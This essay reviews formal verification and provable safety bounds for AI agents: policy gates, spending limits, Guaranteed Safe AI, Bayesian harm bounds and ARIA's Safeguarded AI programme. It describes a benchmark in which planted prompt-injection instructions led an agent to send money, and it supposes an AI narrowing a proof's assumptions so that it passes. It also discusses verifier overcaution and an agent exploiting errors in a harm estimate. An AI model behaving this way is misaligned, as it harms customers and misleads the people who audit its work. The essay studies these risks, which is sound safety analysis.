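Even a careful translator may have to choose between readings of a rule. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but a customer may say yes once to several changes announced together. Yu and colleagues' violation rate of 66.3 per cent without the gate assumes that each change needs its own confirmation. If one yes covers the whole batch, the rate falls to 36.8 per cent, although the agent did the same things. Written rules and their official interpretations can also conflict. *PolicyBank* (2026) cites audits of τ²-bench that found reference answers contradicting the policy they were meant to apply.

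Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 policy requirements for an airline and retail assistant, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that exact checks could enforce 93 of them, or 74 per cent. Most needed only simple code, such as a test that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

Many of the other rules require judgement. For example, the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a programmer could make this rule exact by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is the single word "compensation". An engineer could prove that a gate enforces this version, but it would remove the discretion that a good employee would use and turn away a customer who asked to be paid back for a ruined holiday.

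### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to £10,000 a month with three approved suppliers. Let L be the list of suppliers, B the amount already committed this month, and x the amount of a proposed payment to supplier s. The gate allows the payment only if

s is in L, x > 0 and B + x ≤ 10,000

and it adds x to B before sending the money. The proof uses an invariant, as in the train proofs. B is zero at the start of the month, an allowed payment leaves it at no more than 10,000, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged. However the model behaves, it cannot exceed the limit or pay anyone who is not on the list.

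Sankar and colleagues record each call before it runs, and keep the record if the outcome is unknown. If the gate instead updated B only after the bank had confirmed a payment, two payments of £6,000 sent in quick succession could both pass.

The proof excludes some harms and leaves others open:

| Event | Possible under the rule? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays £50 to a supplier that is not on the list | No |
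| The agent makes four payments of £3,000 in a month | No, the gate refuses the fourth |
| An approved supplier sends an invoice for £4,000 of goods that it never delivered, and the agent pays | Yes |
| The agent pays £9,000 for parts worth £3,000 | Yes |
| The agent orders the wrong part, and the factory stops for a day | Yes |

The rule describes payments, so it gives an output guarantee. Whether the company gets what it paid for depends on the supplier, the goods and the accuracy of the invoice. The formula includes none of these.

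The bound is a tight limit on what the agent can pay out, because a single false invoice for £10,000 would reach it. It is also useful if the company normally spends about £8,000 a month. But it covers only payments, not other harm to the company. A day's lost production could cost more than £10,000, and the proof would still be valid.

The company could also require a warehouse record of the delivery. This would prevent payment for goods with no delivery record, but the guarantee would then rely on the warehouse's records. The guarantee also depends on how the gate gets its facts. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses verified policy code, but a language model fills in the code's inputs during operation. If the model misread the amount on an invoice, the code would run as verified but check the wrong amount.

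In Yu and colleagues' banking test, the rules permitted some harmful payments. Their gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account but allowed payments to anyone in the customer's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent followed a planted instruction by sending money to one of these payees. With a second language model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks and moved $41,250 of simulated money, most of it in a task where the customer had only asked a question. The benchmark counted no successful attacks with either model because the attacker received nothing, but a real customer would have lost the use of the money. Palumbo and colleagues likewise state that their system's guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

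### Verified contracts in a market crash

People using Maker lost money in this way on 12 March 2020. Maker is a lending system that runs on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. Its developers had formally verified the core contracts. Borrowers deposited a cryptocurrency called ether and received dai, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. If the value of a borrower's ether fell below 150 per cent of the debt, the contracts auctioned the ether. For example, a borrower who owed $100 against ether worth $145 would pay a 13 per cent penalty and could expect up to $32 back.

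That day the price of ether fell by more than 40 per cent, and the network became so congested that many automated bidders stopped working. The contracts opened the auctions and accepted the highest bid, as designed. In many auctions the only bid was zero, so the bidder received the ether for nothing. Borrowers lost about $8.3 million worth of ether. Fair prices depended on competition between bidders, which no proof about the code could guarantee.

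The zero bids were also a strategic response to the rules, since a bidder who expected no competition had no reason to offer more. Exact rules can create similar incentives elsewhere. A supplier that learns a purchasing agent's price limit has a reason to raise its prices towards that limit, and a family just below an income cap has a reason not to earn more. The formulas take bids, prices and incomes as inputs and do not describe how people will change them in response to the rules. A proof that covered every possible bid would have to include zero, so it could not guarantee that borrowers would get anything back. Assuming a minimum bid would give a better bound, but somebody would have to make sure a buyer was always willing to pay it.

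Maker first lengthened its auctions to give more bidders time to take part. In 2021 it replaced them with auctions in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys. These depend less on rival bids, but borrowers still need at least one buyer to act before the price falls too far.

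## The argument over extending the engineering record to general AI

Each bound described so far covers a particular machine, network or set of rules. General AI could take on almost any intellectual task, so nobody could list in advance the machines, markets and people it might affect. Some researchers think developers should have to prove such systems safe anyway, and cite engineering as evidence that this is possible. Critics, including the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, reply that engineers have never proved anything of this kind.

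### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, in which an AI system's outputs take effect only after a verifier has checked them against a specification within a world model. They cite the rigorous safety certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices as precedents. They argue that AI systems at least as dangerous as these should meet standards at least as strict, and that the developer should have to supply the evidence.

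Proponents of extending the engineering record to AI also cite bridges. About 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that theory helps, though builders also got better steel. It does not establish a verified bound on the failure rate.

The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

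| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
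| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The spending limit on the purchasing agent comes close to level 5, because the gate enforces it whatever the suppliers do. Similar scales rank specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. A level 7 specification covers everything people might want in every context, and only the top three verifier levels give strong guarantees.

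Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built engineering models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which is generous by the table's definitions. The freight-train model includes a resistance formula whose constants engineers found by experiment, and nobody has derived the formula from fundamental laws. Experts can audit the model, which puts it nearer level 3. The engineering record therefore shows that audited models with measured constants can support useful bounds, but provides little evidence that level 4 is attainable.

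Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-built models may also be too inaccurate for an AI that deals directly with users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For these cases, they want AI to help write the models, for instance as human-readable programs that describe how likely different outcomes are.

Proponents of extending verified safety bounds to general AI have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee to match. An AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. And every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

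The reply about dangerous plans is the weakest, because an AI might predict that its plan will succeed without predicting the plan's side effects, and a safety guarantee has to cover those too. The reply about explicit assumptions is correct, but the designers of the Welsh signalling had also written down their assumption about grip, and that assumption still failed.

### People as sets of possible behaviours

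An accurate model of a person would itself be a general AI, and probably one that nobody could read. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose modelling people nondeterministically. The model lists the behaviours each person might show, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them.

The set of possible human actions is a disturbance set, like those used for wind or friction, so choosing it involves the same trade-off that makes robots freeze in crowds. Nondeterminism provides a way to reason about the set once someone has chosen it, but doesn't determine which actions the set should include.

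Conversation is harder still to bound, because no law of motion limits what a sentence can persuade someone to do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, suggests limiting the information the AI can convey. If the verifier requires proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. In the comments, one reader asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person.

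Nobody knows how many such answers would be safe. Twenty could together carry any of about a million messages, so the limit would have to apply to the AI's whole history of use. The rule also suits few questions, because a request for medical or business advice does not have exactly one solution, as an equation may.

### Designing systems so that they can be verified

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only proof can guarantee control of an AI more intelligent than people, because no amount of intelligence lets anyone prove a falsehood. Proofs are much easier to check than to find, and according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People could therefore accept a design from an AI they did not trust if it came with a proof.

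In their scheme, AI first discovers an algorithm, perhaps by training a neural network. People write the specification, with AI helping them find gaps. AI then writes conventional code together with a proof that the code meets the specification. The deployed program would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Secure hardware would refuse to run code without a valid proof.

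Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design program, computer chips, DNA synthesiser and drones would each operate only with a proof of safety.

A common objection is that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Omohundro replies that engineers need not verify arbitrary programs, because they can design programs to be verifiable. The engineering record supports this. The HACMS team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software before verifying it, and the freight-train researchers replaced an intractable formula with a polynomial that their prover could handle. The same reply answers part of Young's argument in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which reports that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are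 NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest cases, and grid engineers routinely solve useful instances of NP-hard problems.

A proof that something is impossible holds only within a model, and an intelligent opponent will look for actions that the model leaves out. Attackers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. The proposed remedy is to verify the hardware too, down to sensors and memory, and to make it reveal any tampering. Each layer closes one gap but adds new assumptions, for example about the factory that made the chip.

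### The case against

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that no engineered system has the kind of guarantee these researchers want. He reasoned that such proofs would be extremely valuable, so if they were practical, examples would come to mind at once.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its landing computer for design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites figures that put the failure rate of Mars missions at about half and software's share of the risk at about 20 per cent. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

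He also argued that the most serious AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model or measure well enough. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Even a correct proof about a machine would not show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but she accepts that this requires hardware nobody has tampered with.

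Hatfield-Dodds made a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library used by about a million developers, and describes himself as a supporter of formal verification. In his view, the three-part scheme of world model, specification and verifier has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort analysing particular threats directly.

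Hatfield-Dodds also said that the weights of large AI models are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the proposal requires proofs about outputs and their effects within a world model, not about the weights. Similarly, the train monitor can block an unsafe command from any controller, however opaque.

### Proofs about models and proofs about the world

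Dickson's claim combines two questions. One is whether anyone has proved a bound on physical behaviour, and the other is whether such a proof covers a system in service. The freight-train theorem bounds where a train stops, the ACAS X theorems bound how close two aircraft come, and the reactor proofs bound a temperature. These proofs guarantee physical outcomes within their models, so formal proof can cover more than software. But no railway is known to use the verified freight controller, and the ACAS X proofs cover selected encounters, not the whole system.

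The proofs behind systems in service, such as Line 14 in Paris and the AWS authorization engine, cover only the software's decisions. No engineering system described here is both in regular service and covered by a machine-checked proof of a physical outcome, so the engineering record supports Dickson on that point.

It doesn't support his inference that such guarantees would already exist if they were practical. Proofs have been expensive, and railways could meet their regulator's requirements without them. The freight controller's simulated results suggest that a railway could get a useful bound if it measured its brakes carefully. There is no evidence from a deployment, which would test the measurements and assumptions as well as the theorem.

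Some of the disagreement is about what a guarantee is. Dickson described the proposal's supporters as expecting failure rates of 0 per cent. Martinez Suñe objected that the proposal does not rely on zero failure rates and that a specification can include probabilities of harm. Ammann adds that a proof can establish an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1 per cent that a temperature exceeds 15 °C. However, Tegmark and Omohundro do describe an AI that cannot lie, escape or invent bioweapons because these actions are provably impossible for it, so Dickson's description fits some of what he was answering.

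### Fundamental physics or measurement

Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover all energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. He argued that each branch of engineering has models that experiments and formal arguments connect to these laws, and researchers are now writing some of them in Lean.

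Another participant disagreed about how engineers work, arguing that their approximations are specific to each application and that they often fit a model to measurements at the scale they care about. Where they have no good model, the participant said, they overbuild until the unmodelled effects no longer matter. The participant added that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the details of how water freezes under pressure. A third participant, who had experience with molecular simulation, answered that physicists do know how each level of description reduces to the next and what each approximation leaves out.

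The train and reactor examples fit the measurement-based account better. But which account is right matters less for safety than either side assumed. At Talerddig, for example, nobody could have learned from a perfect theory of matter that the rails were slippery that evening.

The point about overbuilding matters more. Overbuilding relies on a loose safety bound, with a wide margin that someone has agreed to pay for. Engineers size that margin for wind, wear and ordinary misuse, but an AI trying to defeat a safeguard could search for a combination of conditions that exceeds it.

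### A safe list for DNA

Both sides use DNA synthesis as an example. Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring a machine to prove its product safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Their paper is more ambitious, because it also describes design programs that produce only what is provably safe for humans.

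The approved list replaces a guarantee about outcomes with one about outputs. Engineers could verify the new guarantee with existing methods, but the board would have to make the biological judgement. The list would also restrict researchers, who would often need a sequence that nobody had approved, because there are more than a billion billion possible sequences of just 30 DNA letters.

Ammann proposes an over-approximation that would need no list. A checker would compare every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and block the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. She accepts that this would also block some helpful gene therapies. The check would not cover sequences that encode a poison or a crop-destroying virus, although the specification Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for DNA synthesis includes toxic substances.

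### Bounding harm when the right model is unknown

The train proofs start from one agreed form of model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a verifier can guarantee given many candidate models, which they call theories, when the true one is unknown.

Each theory i starts with a prior weight P(i), and the weights add up to 1. As data D arrive, Bayes' rule updates each weight to P(i | D), which raises the weight of theories that predicted the data well. Each theory also gives a probability hᵢ that a proposed action causes harm. The verifier needs an upper bound on h*, the probability of harm under the true theory, whose prior weight is P*.

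The true theory's weight can fall by bad luck, but probably not by much. The inverse of that weight never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight therefore never drops below δP*. It follows that

h* ≤ (largest value of P(i | D) × hᵢ) / (δP*)

This bound can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative. A second bound is usually better. The theories are ranked by weight, and a theory is kept in a set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in this set and h* is therefore no greater than the largest hᵢ in the set.

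Suppose there are 1,000 theories with equal prior weights, and δ is 5 per cent, so δP* is 0.00005. After some data, one theory has a weight of 0.9 and implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. The other 999 share the remaining 0.1 equally. With α just below 0.00005, all 1,000 stay in the set.

| Predictions of the other 999 theories | Weighted average of harm | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
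| All predict no harm | 0.00009 | 1.8 | 0.0001 |
| One predicts certain harm, the rest none | 0.00019 | 2.0 | 1 |

The first bound is vacuous in both cases. The second is tight until a single pessimistic theory with a weight of 1 in 10,000 raises it to its maximum. The verifier blocks every action if each one is dangerous according to at least one theory in the set. More data can remove a pessimistic theory, and here cutting its weight by slightly more than half would be enough. But data may never remove a theory that predicts past observations as well as the true one and differs only about future harm. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

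A test of the method used a simulated agent that chose among 10 actions for up to 25 steps. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the run. The agent began with 1,024 equally weighted theories. With α near zero, the verifier rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often exploded. Intermediate values performed much like the simple weighted average, which has no theoretical guarantee. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.

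The theorem also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, which is hard to ensure in an open environment. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include it, but gives each theory less prior weight, which loosens the bound. Real systems would also have to estimate the theories' weights with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues note that the agent might learn to exploit errors in that estimate.

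### When proofs become cheap

In 2023, the best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite for automatic proof was a system that proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in an existing library. AI systems now produce major machine-checked proofs of new results, so the objection that proofs take too much expert labour is much weaker than it was.

Proofs that take less work should make bounds better as well as easier to obtain. Engineers could refine estimates such as the freight controller's limit on the slope ahead, use more detailed models, cover a wider range of disturbances and redo the proof whenever the machine changes.

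Even with AI's help, engineers would still have to measure physical parts such as brakes. Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would help with proving before it helped much with modelling and specification, where most of the difficulty lies. Ammann replied that AI assistants could draft models and generate counterexamples to show people what their specifications had missed. She does not want to automate modelling completely, because an AI's mistakes or hidden aims could then enter the model's assumptions.

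An AI under pressure to deliver a proof might, for example, narrow the disturbance set until the theorem became easy to prove. A proof checker would accept the result because the theorem would be true, and only someone who understood the machine could tell that the assumption was wrong. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann therefore expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as proof becomes automatic, and wants tools that help people audit them.

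### The Safeguarded AI programme

That document, from May 2026, is the revised plan for a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched the programme and Ammann now directs it. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, which check its outputs before they take effect. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) described nine British teams working on methods for safety-critical applications.

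The programme has since changed direction. According to Ammann, AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building modelling and proof tools that any capable AI can use. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

The first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces that a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications will not go ahead, although existing projects will finish. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA* describes funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a verified security product, which other teams will attack with AI tools. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand such attacks.

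ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not any failure to model physical systems, so the change is not evidence that verification fails outside software. But the programme will produce less evidence on whether verification works there than it would have under the original plan. Ammann lists as an open question how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other engineering.

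### Verified AI in bounded domains

A more modest aim than universal guarantees is to verify AI in domains that people understand well. Ammann considers electrical grids, supply chains and the management of research suitable. She excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, as well as chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a safety specification. Many separate applications, each with its own model and specification, could together cover a large part of the economy.

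The best argument for this aim is that it can reduce danger from AI systems that nobody has verified. To cut off a city's power, an AI would have to get through the grid's control software. If that software had no exploitable flaws, and the AI had no physical access and could not deceive the staff, the attack would fail whatever the AI's goals or abilities. This benefit requires no model of the AI or of society, and it builds on the part of the engineering record that has best survived deliberate attack.

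The limit is that general AI causes most concern in domains that people cannot model. Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are necessary. Another reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could do if people used it only where they could prove an answer correct and unique. Neither commenter received a figure. Companies that want AI to do work outside that fraction have a strong reason to use unverified systems.

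Even a well-understood domain may depend on people more than its model suggests. Ammann allows for human behaviour that averages out over large numbers. If 10,000 customers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of buying a medicine on a given day, sales will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. But if a rumour of a shortage doubles everyone's chance at once, sales will be about 2,000, which is practically impossible under the model of independent customers.

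Separate guarantees may also fail to keep the combined system safe, as the two safety procedures did at Überlingen. A verified supply-chain planner could similarly conflict with a verified grid controller by moving factory work to the hours when the grid had the least spare capacity. To rule that out, engineers would need to prove that neither system would violate the assumptions behind the other's guarantee. The more systems they connected, the closer they would come to modelling the open environment they had set out to avoid.
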